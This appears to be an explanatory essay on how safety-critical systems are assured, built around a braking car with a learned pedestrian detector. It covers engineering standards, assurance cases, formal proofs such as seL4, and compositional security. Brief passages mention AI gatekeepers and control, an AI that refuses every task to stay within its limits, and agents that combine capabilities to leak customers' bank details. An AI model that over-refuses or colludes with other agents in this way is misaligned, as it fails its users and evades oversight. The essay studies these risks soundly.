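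A car that perceives its surroundings and decides what to do creates a problem for these standards. fortiss (2020), the Bavarian research institute where Putzer and Wozniak worked, described it bluntly: developers could build a fully automated vehicle but could not verify that it was safe in every driving situation. Putzer and Wozniak argue that existing standards implicitly assume a closed environment, whereas such a car will meet situations that nobody imagined during its design. Their response is a "reference lifecycle" modelled on the one in IEC 61508. Putzer and Wozniak, in *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, a revised version from October 2020, report that it inspired the German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61. Applied to the braking car, it has seven phases:

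1. Initiation. The team establishes what it is developing, where customers will use it and how trustworthy it must be, and the company assembles people competent to do the work.
2. Solution level. The team describes the car together with its driver, pedestrians, other traffic and the street, and decides what the car does and what it leaves to the driver.
3. System level. Engineers divide the car's functions among subsystems such as the camera, the computer and the brake controller, and trace each trustworthiness requirement down to the part that has to meet it.
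4. Technology level. For electronics and conventional software, teams follow existing standards such as ISO 26262. For the learned detector they follow a template process called an AI Blueprint.
5. Integration, verification and validation. Engineers check the assembled car first, and then the car in its intended setting.
6. Acceptance and release. The team completes the assurance case, and the company decides whether to sell the car.
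7. Market surveillance. The manufacturer monitors cars on the road, corrects faults and tries to prevent new ones.

The phases are in logical order, but a team can repeat them or work on several at once. Most are familiar from IEC 61508. The main addition is the solution level, which Putzer and Wozniak consider the relevant origin of all hazards because most hazards arise from placing a system in an environment, not from the system itself. The wet street example supports their view, since the hazard lay in no single part of the car.

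The process view and the systems view hardly differ on where hazards come from, and a team could well use STPA as its method of analysis at the solution level. The two views differ over what the finished analysis proves. For Leveson, it is a source of design constraints, and its value depends on whether the car enforces them. For Putzer and Wozniak, carrying out the analysis by a suitable method is also part of the proof that the car is trustworthy.

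The team begins the solution level with two descriptions. The first treats the car as a black box and describes only its behaviour towards its surroundings. It might state, for example, that the car brakes for people at up to 50 km/h and that the driver must keep watching the road. The second adds only the skills this behaviour requires, such as detecting people, estimating grip and choosing a speed. The team also sets acceptance criteria at this stage, before anyone knows how well the detector will perform, because a team that has seen the test results can be tempted to write criteria the car already meets.

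### Conflicting aspects and a single level

At the solution level the team also has to resolve conflicts between requirements. Signed messages to the brake controller, for example, improve security but add delay. If checking a signature takes 50 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels another 0.7 metres before it begins to slow. The team can buy a faster chip, lower the speed limit slightly, or accept the extra distance if there is room for it. Security also conflicts with usability, since a car is harder to service if the mechanic must obtain an electronic key before working on the brakes. The lifecycle requires the team to make a choice and provides a document for justifying it, but doesn't prescribe which choice to make.

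Each aspect may have its own scale, such as an integrity level for safety and an assurance level for security. Putzer and Wozniak ask for special care in combining them during the analysis. Someone who implements one unit of software needs to know only how well that unit must perform. The lifecycle therefore gives each trustworthiness requirement a trustworthiness performance level, which expresses the required performance on a single scale.

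This simplifies the programmer's work, but Putzer and Wozniak give no rule for calculating the level, and both obvious rules have drawbacks. If the team takes the highest of the separate levels, a function that stores camera pictures might get the strictest treatment throughout because of privacy, although its failure endangers nobody. If the team takes the average, several low levels could offset a high one for safety. Since averaging can lead to people being hurt, while taking the highest level only wastes money, a cautious team would take the highest and keep the separate levels on record.

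### What the July 2025 parts contain

The German rule, published by the electrotechnical association VDE (2021), has six parts. Part 1 defines terms. Part 2 deals with management and divides the duties into those of the company, those during a project and those after release. Parts 3, 4 and 5 cover the solution, system and technology levels, and so contain most of the design work. Part 6 deals with the time after release.

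The current editions of these three parts date from July 2025. The solution-level part covers the whole application, including the setting in which the system works. According to VDE, the design phase now explicitly includes interaction with people and the environment, which goes beyond the classic limits of a machine. It runs from the system and its components through integration and verification to acceptance. For the technology level, VDE (2022) summarises an earlier draft in which developers of hardware and conventional software use existing standards, while developers of AI elements get instructions, with examples, for defining, qualifying and applying a blueprint.

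These parts fill in the middle of the lifecycle, but some of their content probably predates 2025. VDE's *Trustworthy AI* (2023) had already announced that the rule was complete, at almost 600 pages. In it, Ralph Welge, co-chair of the working group, acknowledged gaps in the verification methods and asked industry to test the rule in use. So a team can follow the lifecycle and still reach the verification phase without an adequate method for its learned detector.

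The Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, reviewed the rule before its design parts were finished. It recommended the rule and praised its systematic structure, in which each section sets objectives, each objective leads to tasks, and each task consists of activities. But it found one section in which the objective, the task and the activity were almost identical, since all three were to define the applicable aspects of trustworthiness. A team could complete all three by writing one list. This is a general weakness of process evidence, because a record can show that an activity took place without showing that anybody thought hard about it.

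### Correct or safe?

Rushby's more basic objection is that standards such as IEC 61508 and DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, prescribe evidence but leave the claims and the argument largely implicit. In his account, certification needs all three: claims about which harms are unacceptable, evidence, and an argument that leads from the evidence to the claims. Rushby cites critics who call DO-178B a standard for correct software, not for safe systems, because its purpose is to establish that the software matches its specification. A developer can report that a box passed its level A tests without explaining how its software relates to any hazard of the aircraft.

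The lander's software was correct in this sense, and so were the parts of the car in the wet street. ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, so a team could comply fully with it and still sell that car.

Defenders can answer that no standard in the family works alone. In aviation, separate guidelines (ARP4754 and ARP4761) cover system development and safety assessment, and the results determine the software level. If programmers add a requirement that does not come from the system requirements, DO-178C requires them to report it to the system's safety assessors. For cars, a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when everything works as specified but performs inadequately. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 themselves begin with a hazard analysis. Once the specification includes safety requirements, meeting it is a large part of safety.

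This is a good answer to the criticism that the standards ignore hazards, but it depends on someone having written the right requirements. Following several standards in turn does not guarantee that.

The reply is less successful on the missing argument from compliance to safety. ISO 26262 requires a safety case, and the IEC draft suggests one as a way to demonstrate conformity. But the safety case IEC describes has to show that the system meets all relevant requirements of the standard in its intended environment, which is an argument for compliance. The step from compliance to safety still relies on the committee's experience, as Rushby found. Putzer and Wozniak ask for more, because their assurance case must include an argument that the system itself is sufficiently trustworthy.

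Leaving that step to a committee has some advantages. Its members have seen many projects fail, while an applicant knows mostly its own projects and has a strong incentive to write a flattering argument. Fixed requirements also let an authority compare suppliers and tell them in advance what it will expect. Rushby concedes that prescriptive standards can be very effective where long experience supports the methods and each system closely resembles the last.

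The same concession makes the defence weaker for new technology. A company developing its fifth conventional brake controller and its assessor can both draw on experience from the previous four. For the first car with a learned pedestrian detector, much of that experience concerns a different technology. The records may be just as complete, but there is less reason to think that the work they document prevents accidents.

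## The product view: safety can be specified, proved and argued from direct evidence

A reviewer who holds the product view wants to know how well the detector finds people before reading how the team developed it. The best-known statement of this view is *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), by a committee of the US National Research Council. It calls software "guilty until proven innocent" and argues against calling a system dependable because of the method its developers used.

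The committee reasons from quality control in manufacturing, where a factory can break a few bolts from a batch and infer the strength of the rest because the same process made them all. Software teams rarely make the same thing twice, so one good program is weak evidence about the next. The committee accepts that better processes can lead to better software, but considers the correlation too weak to serve as evidence of dependability. It also complains that hardly anyone had collected data on which methods work. With so little data, neither the claim that disciplined development works nor the claim that it fails can be made with confidence.

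### Turning properties into functions

Putzer and Wozniak call non-functional properties "not directly implementable". Supporters of the product view reply that many of these properties are ordinary behaviour, mislabelled. Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016), in *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, examined 11 specifications from five companies, for systems in fields such as finance and railways. They collected 346 requirements that the companies had labelled as non-functional or as qualities. After dropping those that were too vague or concerned the development process, and splitting up the compound ones, they had 530.

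Of these, 74.7% described behaviour. About half of the total (51.5%) described behaviour visible from outside the system, such as a maximum delay, and 23.2% described behaviour inside it, such as restarting a crashed component. The remaining 25.3% concerned how developers build or represent the system, for example which operating system it must run on. Eckhardt and colleagues conclude that engineers could specify and analyse most of these requirements like any other function, and could write system tests for about half.

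In practice, engineers often treat functional and quality requirements differently. Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016), in *On the Distinction of Functional and Quality Requirements in Practice*, surveyed 103 practitioners. Of those who documented quality requirements, 85% kept them separate from functional requirements. One respondent said that test cases are quite easy to derive from functional requirements, but that no method exists for deriving them from quality requirements. If most quality requirements describe behaviour, many teams are not testing properties that they could test.

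The 75% figure needs some caution. In a pre-study, independent raters agreed so little that the researchers had to revise their scheme, and two of them then classified every requirement together. Wording also affected the result; for example, "the system shall authenticate the user" counted as external behaviour, but "the system shall contain an authentication component" counted as internal. Safety is not one of the study's seven quality classes, so the figure is better evidence about security and reliability than about safety.

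Even if the figure is right, a system's behaviour does not belong to any one component. Testers can check "stop before reaching a person" on a track, but the camera, software, brakes, tyres and road produce that behaviour together. The study is good evidence that these properties are precise enough to specify, but it is not evidence that any single part has them.

Puik (2026), in *From Taxonomy to Intervention*, describes three ways experienced designers achieve such a property. If they can, they turn it into functions, such as an emergency stop. If the property adds up across the parts, as mass and cost do, they give each part a budget. If it arises from interactions, they keep it as a requirement on the whole system and validate it when they put the parts together.

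The braking car needs all three. The speed limiter is a function. The half second before the brakes engage is a budget, with perhaps 100 milliseconds for the camera, 200 for the detector, 50 for the braking software and 150 for building up pressure. These times add up because the steps follow one another. Whether the car stops in time on a wet street has to be tested on the whole car.

Budgets can fail if the property is not a simple sum, because every part can stay within its share while the system still lacks the property. Validation of the whole system can fail by revealing a problem too late to fix. Functionalisation can fail if the property is not fully translated into functions, in which case every function works but the property is still missing. The first version of the car, which had no limiter, failed this way in the rain.

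The first question in Puik's decision scheme is whether designers can turn a property into functions, and Puik gives safety as an example where they can. A team that stopped at that answer would have shipped the first version of the car. But Puik allows designers to combine methods, and the wet street shows why safety usually needs a combination. The scheme draws on three decades of engineering experience, but Puik acknowledges that nobody has validated it empirically. It also deals with one property at a time, so it doesn't help designers when signed messages improve security but delay the brakes.

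### From the specification to the street

An incomplete translation is easier to find if engineers write down what connects the software to the world. The National Research Council committee distinguishes a requirement, which concerns the physical world, from a specification, which describes what the software does at its interface. Assumptions about the surroundings have to fill the gap. Jackson (2010), in *how to prevent disasters*, writes the relation as a formula:

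A ∧ S ⇒ R

If the assumptions A hold and the machine meets its specification S, the requirement R must follow.

The committee's example is an Airbus that landed in heavy wind at Warsaw in 1993. The software allowed reverse thrust only when both main landing gears were compressed, which the designers took as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, overran the runway and hit an embankment. The software met its specification but not the requirement, which was to block reverse thrust only in the air. Meeting the specification would have guaranteed the requirement only if an aircraft were always airborne when its main landing gears were not both compressed.

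Jackson shows how a computer can help to find such gaps. In the example, a door protects people from a power source, and a controller switches the power off when a sensor reports that the door is open. The requirement is that nobody touches the source while it is live. Jackson modelled this in Alloy, a program that searches for counterexamples. Alloy first found a case in which the power was already on at the start, because Jackson had forgotten to state the initial conditions. It then found a case in which a person opened the door and touched the source before the controller could react. Jackson added the assumption that nobody is that fast, and Alloy found no counterexample in the 2,366 cases it analysed.

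Here the tool found the gap, rather than the expert review on which Leveson relies, but an expert still has to decide whether the added assumption is true. It would be false if someone moved their hands quickly enough, and a lock that delays the door's opening might be a better remedy.

We can do the same for the car. Let *v* be its speed, *t* the delay before braking, *a* the deceleration and *d* the detection range. The car stops in time if

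*vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d*

Solving for the highest safe speed gives

*v* = *a*(√(*t*² + 2*d*/*a*) − *t*)

This gives the limiter's 44 km/h when the wet-street figures are used. The derivation covers every combination of range, grip and delay, whereas a track test covers only one.

One obvious counterexample is a person who steps out from behind a parked van 8 metres ahead. Even on a dry road, the car can stop within 8 metres only if it is travelling at 29 km/h or less. Jackson's method offers three remedies. The manufacturer could reduce the goal by promising to stop only for people in view from the full detection range, rely on a further assumption that nobody steps out from behind vans, or change the design so that the car slows down beside parked vehicles. Only the design change protects the pedestrian, but if the manufacturer writes down the reduced goal or the assumption, a city or an authority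 can see what the car does not do and refuse to buy or approve it.

### What the seL4 proofs establish

The speed rule protects people only if the software obeys it. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that a program meets its specification. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that divides memory and processor time among programs).

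Its developers have proved that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes and nothing more, and for some processors they have extended the proof to the compiled machine code. Security proofs also show that a program running on the kernel cannot, without authorisation, change another program's data, interfere with its access to resources or learn its secrets. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, completed the proof about secrets for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026.

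seL4's developers report that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code, about 10,000 lines, since they completed the first proof in 2009. They also report finding defects over the same period in mature but unverified versions of the kernel, and small ones in every kind of code that the proofs leave out. Good engineering culture alone would not explain the difference, because the same project produced both the verified and the unverified code. Part of the difference may still come from the type of code, since much of the unverified code deals directly with hardware, where mistakes are easy to make.

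The guarantee holds only under stated assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, including:

- about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, which the developers have reviewed but not proved correct;
- about 1,200 lines of start-up code;
- the management of caches, the processor's fast temporary memory;
- hardware that works as described;
- devices that do not misuse direct access to memory.

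The proof about secrets also leaves out timing leaks, in which one program infers something from how long another takes. These assumptions sometimes fail. In July 2026 the developers announced in the release notes for seL4 (2026) that they had fixed a possible crash in cache maintenance on an older Arm design.

If the braking car runs on seL4, the kernel can stop a fault in the music player from altering the speed limiter. But the car's camera may well write its pictures directly into memory to save time, and a faulty camera driver could then overwrite the kernel. Engineers would have to verify that driver too, or the proof would not apply to the car. However strong the proof is, it does not cover pedestrians or increase the detector's range.

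The usual objection to such proofs was the effort they required. In 2007 the National Research Council committee considered formal methods effective only for small and medium-sized critical systems. AI has since greatly reduced that effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the language model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues used AI agents to prove key security properties of the main software library for Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), Kaashoek and Zeldovich are applying AI agents to another kernel. Their method covers interrupts and direct memory access, which may shorten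 the list of assumptions.

A small program checks the Signal proofs, so nobody has to read their roughly 6.5 million lines. People do have to make sure that the specifications and processor descriptions the proofs depend on are correct, but these are only about 26,000 lines, or 250 times less to review. A mistake in them would now do the most damage, because a computer can produce a valid proof of the wrong property.

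### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from programs to their effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of methods with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

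For the car, the world model would cover grip, braking and how people move, and the specification might cap the probability of hitting someone in an hour of driving. The verifier could check a neural network's proposed speed without analysing the network, by rejecting any speed above the calculated limit. This helps less with perception, because the car locates people only through the learned detector.

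Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0, which means having no model, to level 5, which requires the specification to hold in every possible world. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and one proved consistent with the laws of physics is at level 4. Developers may mix levels, for example by using a stronger model for a car's brakes and a weaker one for pedestrians. A model can allow a set of possible movements for a person instead of predicting one, and the verifier then checks the car against each movement.

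Such caution limits the car's speed. If the set includes a person who steps out 2 metres ahead, the car may drive at no more than about 10 km/h on a dry road. If the designers leave that person out, the proof still holds but does not guarantee that person's safety.

Critics object that the world is too complex to model well enough, but Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. They calculate that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a step lasts a second, an hour of driving has 3,600 steps. With an ε of one in a million, the guaranteed probability for that hour is 99.64%, which still permits a failure about every 280 hours. To guarantee fewer than one failure in ten million hours, ε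 would have to be below about 3 in 100 billion. The real failure rate may be far lower, because an error in the model need not cause a collision, but the proof cannot show that.

They also reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on road tests, since those tests assume that next year's streets will resemble this year's. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would itself show that accurate world models are possible. That argument does not help with the car, because a car can kill someone without any plan.

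Later work has not removed the difficulty of building the model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a literature review, concludes that accurate prediction alone does not make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn a predictive model together with a symbolic version that a verifier can analyse, but presents this as a vision for future research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that guarantees can also be limited to some modules of a system. This aim is more modest and closer to what seL4 has achieved.

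The British research agency ARIA, where Dalrymple worked, has also changed course. Its Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. ARIA has moved £18 million from adapting AI models to tools for modelling and proof, and its first field of application is cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because engineers can specify what a program must never do far more easily than they can specify what a street may contain.

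### An assurance case for the braking car

Proofs cover only part of what a buyer or an authority needs to know. An assurance case combines them with tests and other evidence. The National Research Council committee asks for explicit claims, evidence and expertise. A claim must state the property and the assumptions about the surroundings, and should preferably include a number. The number may differ between failures of the same device. The committee suggests that a railway signal might wrongly show "stop" once in 10,000 hours, which only causes delay, but wrongly show "go" no more than once in 100 million hours.

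The committee calls this approach goal-based. Developers choose their own methods but must show that the results support the claim, so they can use new technology that no standard yet covers. They need more skill to work this way, which is why the committee includes expertise in its list.

A small case for the car could have as its top claim that the car stops before it reaches a person in its path, with at most one failure in 100,000 encounters. The claim covers encounters on town streets at up to 50 km/h, dry or wet, by day or under street lamps, in which the person has been in view in the car's path from the assumed detection range onwards. Five sub-claims support the top claim.

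| Sub-claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| If the assumed range, grip and delay are right, a car within the speed limit stops in time | The derivation of the highest safe speed |
| The software enforces the limit, and no other program in the car can change it | A proof about the limiter's code; a verified kernel; a check that its assumptions hold in this car |
| The detector finds people at the assumed range or further | Track trials with dummies and recorded street scenes, sorted by weather and light |
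| The brakes reach the assumed deceleration within the assumed delay | Brake tests on wet and dry asphalt with worn tyres |
| Customers get the versions that the team analysed and tested | Build and installation records |

The last row is process evidence, which the committee expects every case to include, because a proof about one version of the software does not apply to the car if the factory installs another. The product view therefore still requires records, but each record has to support a particular claim about the car.

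The third row is the weakest because it depends on a learned component and the trials cover only a small part of what happens on streets. A few days on a track provide far too little evidence to support the number in the top claim.

A good reviewer looks for a doubt that would defeat the case. Suppose the team ran all its trials with a clean camera. On a winter road, salt and dirt cover the lens and reduce the detection range from 25 metres to 18. The software still uses the 25-metre figure, so the car approaches at 44 km/h on the wet road and hits the pedestrian at about 27 km/h. The conclusion of the case is then false, even though all the evidence in the table is still true.

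The team could answer with the constraint from the umbrella scenario, a speed limit that follows the detection range. That analysis left open how a car can estimate its range. One way is for the software to compare the distance at which the camera recognises lane markings with the recorded distance for a clean lens. If the camera now recognises them only at a shorter distance, the car slows to the limit for the shortest approved range, a speed from which it can stop within 18 metres. The team then repeats the trials with measured amounts of dirt and adds the results to the case. Some doubt remains, because a patch of dirt might hide a child at the kerb while the markings stay clear, so the trials must include patches as well as an even film.

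### How much confidence an argument deserves

Rushby separates two kinds of uncertainty in judging a case. One is how often the car will fail, and the other is how far to trust the reasoning behind that estimate. For example, a reviewer might be 95% confident that the car fails in at most one encounter in 100,000. Standards usually merge the two by requiring more evidence at higher levels without specifying which uncertainty each item reduces.

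A common way to increase confidence in a case is to give it two "legs", or independent lines of evidence for the same claim. Suppose track trials and an analysis of recorded street scenes both support the claim about the detector's range, and each has a 10% chance of misleading the reviewer. If the two are independent, both mislead in only 1% of cases. But if half of each 10% comes from one shared mistake, such as using only pictures taken through a clean lens, both mislead in slightly more than 5% of cases. The second leg then adds much less confidence than it would if the two were independent.

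Rushby recommends Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of probabilities that make such dependence explicit. These networks can show, surprisingly, that further successful trials reduce confidence in the tests instead of raising confidence in the car. After thousands of trials without a failure, a reviewer may reasonably begin to suspect the instrument that is supposed to record failures. Rushby reports that this anomaly disappears if one leg supports an unconditional claim, for example with a proof that the software never exceeds the limit. The reviewer may still doubt the proof, but no longer has to combine that doubt with an estimate of how often the property fails. The probabilities in the network are still expert judgements, and a precise result can make them look more certain than they are.

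Ammann expects that as AI produces more proofs, trust will depend increasingly on their specifications and assumptions, which people must audit. The ARIA programme therefore funds tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also funds work on how a manufacturer can pass a proof to a regulator, who needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system actually in use.

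Reviewers must also be able to follow the argument. The National Research Council committee suggests that reviewing a case should cost at most a tenth of what it cost to write. The slides *5 Criteria for Credibility* warn that it is dangerous when no single person understands the whole case. A mistake can go unnoticed in a long, orderly document, as one did in the safety case for the British Nimrod aircraft.

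This gives designers a reason to build systems whose safety is easy to argue for. Jackson's group analysed a proton therapy centre, which treats tumours with a particle beam, and found that the software for the treatment room door was entangled with the logging software. If logging failed, the software abandoned the safety action, although a separate hardware system also protected people. The emergency stop button likewise relied on general-purpose software, such as the operating system and an event queue. Jackson proposed a separate emergency stop unit, so that the safety argument for this function would not have to cover the rest of the software.

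The committee calls it independence when a small component guarantees a property of the whole system even if other parts fail. The committee agrees with the systems view that dependability is not an intrinsic property of software, but designers can influence how many parts a safety property depends on. The emergency stop still needs sound wiring, a mechanism that blocks the beam and a member of staff who presses the button, but that is far less than it would need if it relied on every program in the building.

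## Do the properties of parts carry over to the whole?

Few engineers would dispute the location claim for a single camera. *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1*, from the Norwegian certification company DNV, goes further and claims that nobody can determine a property such as safety by studying components separately from the system. If so, nobody could work out the safety of the braking car from separate studies of its camera, software and brakes. Mathematicians can test that claim exactly for some properties.

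### Properties that add up

Computer scientists describe what a system can do by its traces. A trace is a record of one possible run, listing the inputs and outputs at every step. For the car, a step might last 10 milliseconds, and its inputs and outputs might be the speed, the positions of any people the detector finds and the command to the brakes. A property of traces is the set of traces the designers would accept. For example, "the car never exceeds its speed limit" is the set of traces in which the speed stays within the limit at every step. The car has this property if every trace it can produce is in the set.

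The definition comes from Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, describes two reasons it appeals to engineers. First, every property of this kind combines a "safety" property, that something bad never happens, with a "liveness" property, that something good eventually does. (Safety here is a technical term unrelated to injury. "The radio never plays above volume 10" is a safety property.) Second, a system that has a property of traces keeps it when the system is narrowed. Suppose a design allows the car to start braking anywhere between 20 and 25 metres from a person, and the finished product always starts at 25. The programmers have only removed runs, and the runs that remain were already acceptable. This narrowing, called refinement, is the normal route from a specification to a product.

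Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport added assumptions about the surroundings, so that a part has to keep its guarantee only while the assumptions hold. In the car, the detector might guarantee to report anyone within 25 metres, assuming the car is slow enough for sharp pictures. The braking software might guarantee to keep the car that slow, assuming the detector reports correctly. Although each guarantee relies on the other, the reasoning works for safety properties if each part keeps its guarantee for at least one step longer than the other part keeps its own. The car starts parked, so its first pictures are sharp and the first reports are correct. The speed is therefore right at the next step, and so on for the whole journey. Together with the grip of the road and the strength of the brakes, these guarantees imply that the car stops in time. No single part has that property, but engineers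 can derive it from what they know about each part and the connections between them.

Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, extends this reasoning to hierarchies such as supervised teams of AI agents. Each component has a condition it must always satisfy, a rule for how it may change, and a vote on every joint change. The level above checks the votes and any constraints the components share. Gopinath proved that if every component and every connecting level meets its local obligations, the whole hierarchy meets its top-level specification. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has confirmed the result. Applying it to a real system still requires a proof that the system and its effects on the outside world match the model. Gopinath also points out that an AI system that refuses every task stays within any limit on its behaviour. A specification therefore has to include what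 the system must be able to do.

### Why secrecy is different

Some security properties are not properties of traces. For example, a machine might take a secret input of 0 or 1 at every step and produce a public output of 0 or 1. It keeps the input secret if every public output it can produce is compatible with every possible secret input.

McLean compares two such machines. The first can produce every combination of inputs and outputs, so someone who sees 0110 on the public side learns nothing about the secret input, which could be anything. The second machine's public output always repeats the secret input from the previous step. Every run of the second machine is also a possible run of the first, so the second is a refinement of the first, but anyone watching its public output can read the secret.

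Whether a machine keeps secrets depends on which runs are possible, so we cannot tell by examining its runs one at a time. Removing some of the possible runs preserves any property that every individual run (trace) has, but it can destroy secrecy. A programmer can therefore implement a secure specification correctly and still produce an insecure program by removing options that the specification left open.

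Like secrecy, average response time over all runs is not a property of individual traces, but engineers can approximate it by the average over one long run. McLean doubts that secrecy has an equally simple substitute. Abadi and Lamport's method of combining proofs does not apply directly to secrecy, so security researchers had to study separately what happens when they connect two secure machines.

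### Side by side, in a chain and with feedback

The answer depends on how one defines secrecy and on how one connects the machines. McLean examines four definitions:

- Separability: any possible history on the secret side could accompany any possible history on the public side.
- Noninference: whatever public users see could also have happened with no activity on the secret side.
- Generalised noninterference: any secret inputs could accompany any public history, though the secret outputs may then differ.
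- Generalised noninference: whatever public users see could also have happened with no secret inputs.

The table gives the result of joining two machines that both meet the same definition. In a chain, the first machine's output is the second machine's input. With feedback, the second machine also sends its output back to the first.

| Definition | Side by side | In a chain | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
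| Separability | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Noninference | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Generalised noninterference | Survives | Survives | Depends on the machines |
| Generalised noninference | Survives | Survives | Depends on the machines |

An example from the security researcher Daryl McCullough shows the problem with feedback. Two machines process secret messages and pass them back and forth. When a public user sends the command "cancel", processing stops, and a machine with no message left to process outputs "nothing to cancel" half the time. On its own, a fast enough machine has always finished its messages before the command arrives, so the public user sees this output half the time whatever happens on the secret side.

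In the joined system, a hostile program on the secret side can choose whether to put messages in. If it puts none in, both machines are empty and both make the announcement 25% of the time. If it puts messages in, at least one machine always holds one, so the public never sees both announcements. The program can use this difference to send secret information to the public. McLean calculates that this leaks roughly a sixth of a bit per cancellation, so about six cancellations reveal one secret bit, although neither machine leaked anything alone.

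Feedback can break secrecy by removing alternative runs that secrecy depends on. With feedback, each machine's output has to fit the other's input at every step, and many pairs of runs that fit at first later stop fitting. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference composes as long as there is no feedback. They also found a way to join systems with feedback that preserves non-interference.

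Designers who need feedback could choose separability, but then nothing on the public side may affect the secret side. A separable system therefore cannot record public users' actions in an audit file and send that file out on a secret channel.

Joining parts can also create security. In *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, Mantel (2002) derived many of the known results from a single lemma about merging runs of the parts into a run of the whole. The lemma also shows that a system can acquire security properties that nobody has proved for any of its parts. For example, a designer may connect an unverified, possibly hostile program to the secret side if the program cannot produce anything a public user sees. Such a program trivially meets most definitions of secrecy, so only the components that handle both secret and public data need a proof.

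The choice of definition matters for tools that programmers use, such as Jif and SPARK Examiner. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld studied a condition these tools enforce, which forbids leaks through the content of public messages but lets a secret determine whether a program gets stuck. Suppose one program sends a public message if the secret is 0 and loops silently forever if it is 1. A second program handles no secrets and keeps printing whether a message has arrived. Each program meets the condition alone, but if both keep running, the second program's output eventually reveals the secret. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show that a stricter condition, which also forbids leaks through getting stuck, still holds when programs that meet it are combined.

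These theorems count against the claim that security is not a property of any component. A single machine can satisfy any of the four definitions, and some definitions carry over to any combination. For the others, the whole can lack the property even when every part has it. In those cases too, the property of the whole can be explained, since McLean could calculate the leak from complete descriptions of the two machines and their connections.

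A recent theorem about AI agents needs the same qualification. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents that cannot reach any forbidden capability alone may reach one together. This happens when the forbidden goal requires several capabilities at once. For example, one agent might be able to read customers' bank details but not send anything out, while another can send emails but not read the details. Spera reports knowing of no earlier formal proof of this kind, though security researchers had already proved related failures for secrecy in the 1990s. The theorem shows that checking what each agent can do alone is not enough, but a reviewer who combined the lists of every agent's capabilities would find the danger.

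### Emergence or ignorance?

Rushby suspects that "emergence" is, in this context, "more glitter than substance". Traffic jams, for example, follow from the behaviour of individual cars, and look emergent only when the description of that behaviour omits the rule that faster cars must brake when they cannot overtake. He attributes unexpected failures of whole systems to three kinds of ignorance.

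Engineers may not know all the requirements. The car might brake correctly for a person at a level crossing and come to rest on the tracks, because nobody thought to require that it never stop there. They may not know everything a component can do, for instance that the detector slows down when its computer overheats. Or they may not know all the interactions. Rushby writes the last case in symbols:

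A ∥ B ⊢ P, A ∥ C ⊢ Q, but A ∥ B ∥ C ⊬ P

Components A and B together satisfy P, and A and C together satisfy Q, but with all three in place P fails.

In the car, let A be the camera with its detector and B the braking software. Together they make the car stop in time, which is P. Now add C, a controller that dims the headlamps when the camera sees an oncoming car. Together, A and C avoid dazzling other drivers, which is Q. On a wet evening the lamps dim and the detection range falls below the 25 metres that the braking software assumes, so the car stops too late, as it did with the dirty lens, even though every component and both pairs work as intended.

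This account of such accidents is convincing, but it is easier to apply afterwards, because once investigators understand a failure they can always describe it as something the designers did not know. Rushby also concedes that some complex systems have no accurate description simpler than the system itself, and he calls widespread emergent misbehaviour seemingly inevitable. He and those who hold the systems view therefore disagree more about the word "emergent" than about what to expect from a large system.

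It would help to know how large the ignorance is. Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, offer a way to find out. They split a safety goal for the whole system into goals for its subsystems and allow for an unknown remainder, X:

system goal = goal 1 ∧ goal 2 ∧ … ∧ X

For the braking car, the subsystem goals could be detection at 25 metres, a speed within the limit and a minimum deceleration. The effect of the headlamps would be part of X until someone noticed it. The designers then try to make X as small as possible.

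Black and Koopman monitored a semi-autonomous vehicle while it ran, checking both the system's goals and the subsystems' goals. The subsystem monitors caught some violations of the system's goals but missed others, so meeting the subsystem goals did not guarantee meeting the system's goals. Monitoring at both levels also revealed safety-related errors that human testers might not have noticed. Rushby objects that adding goals together is an impoverished view of how components interact, because it leaves out what each part assumes about the others. That criticism is fair, but the monitors are still useful. Engineers can count the violations that the subsystem monitors miss, and each one is evidence about what the subsystem goals leave out.

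### Partitioning, and why authorities certify whole aircraft

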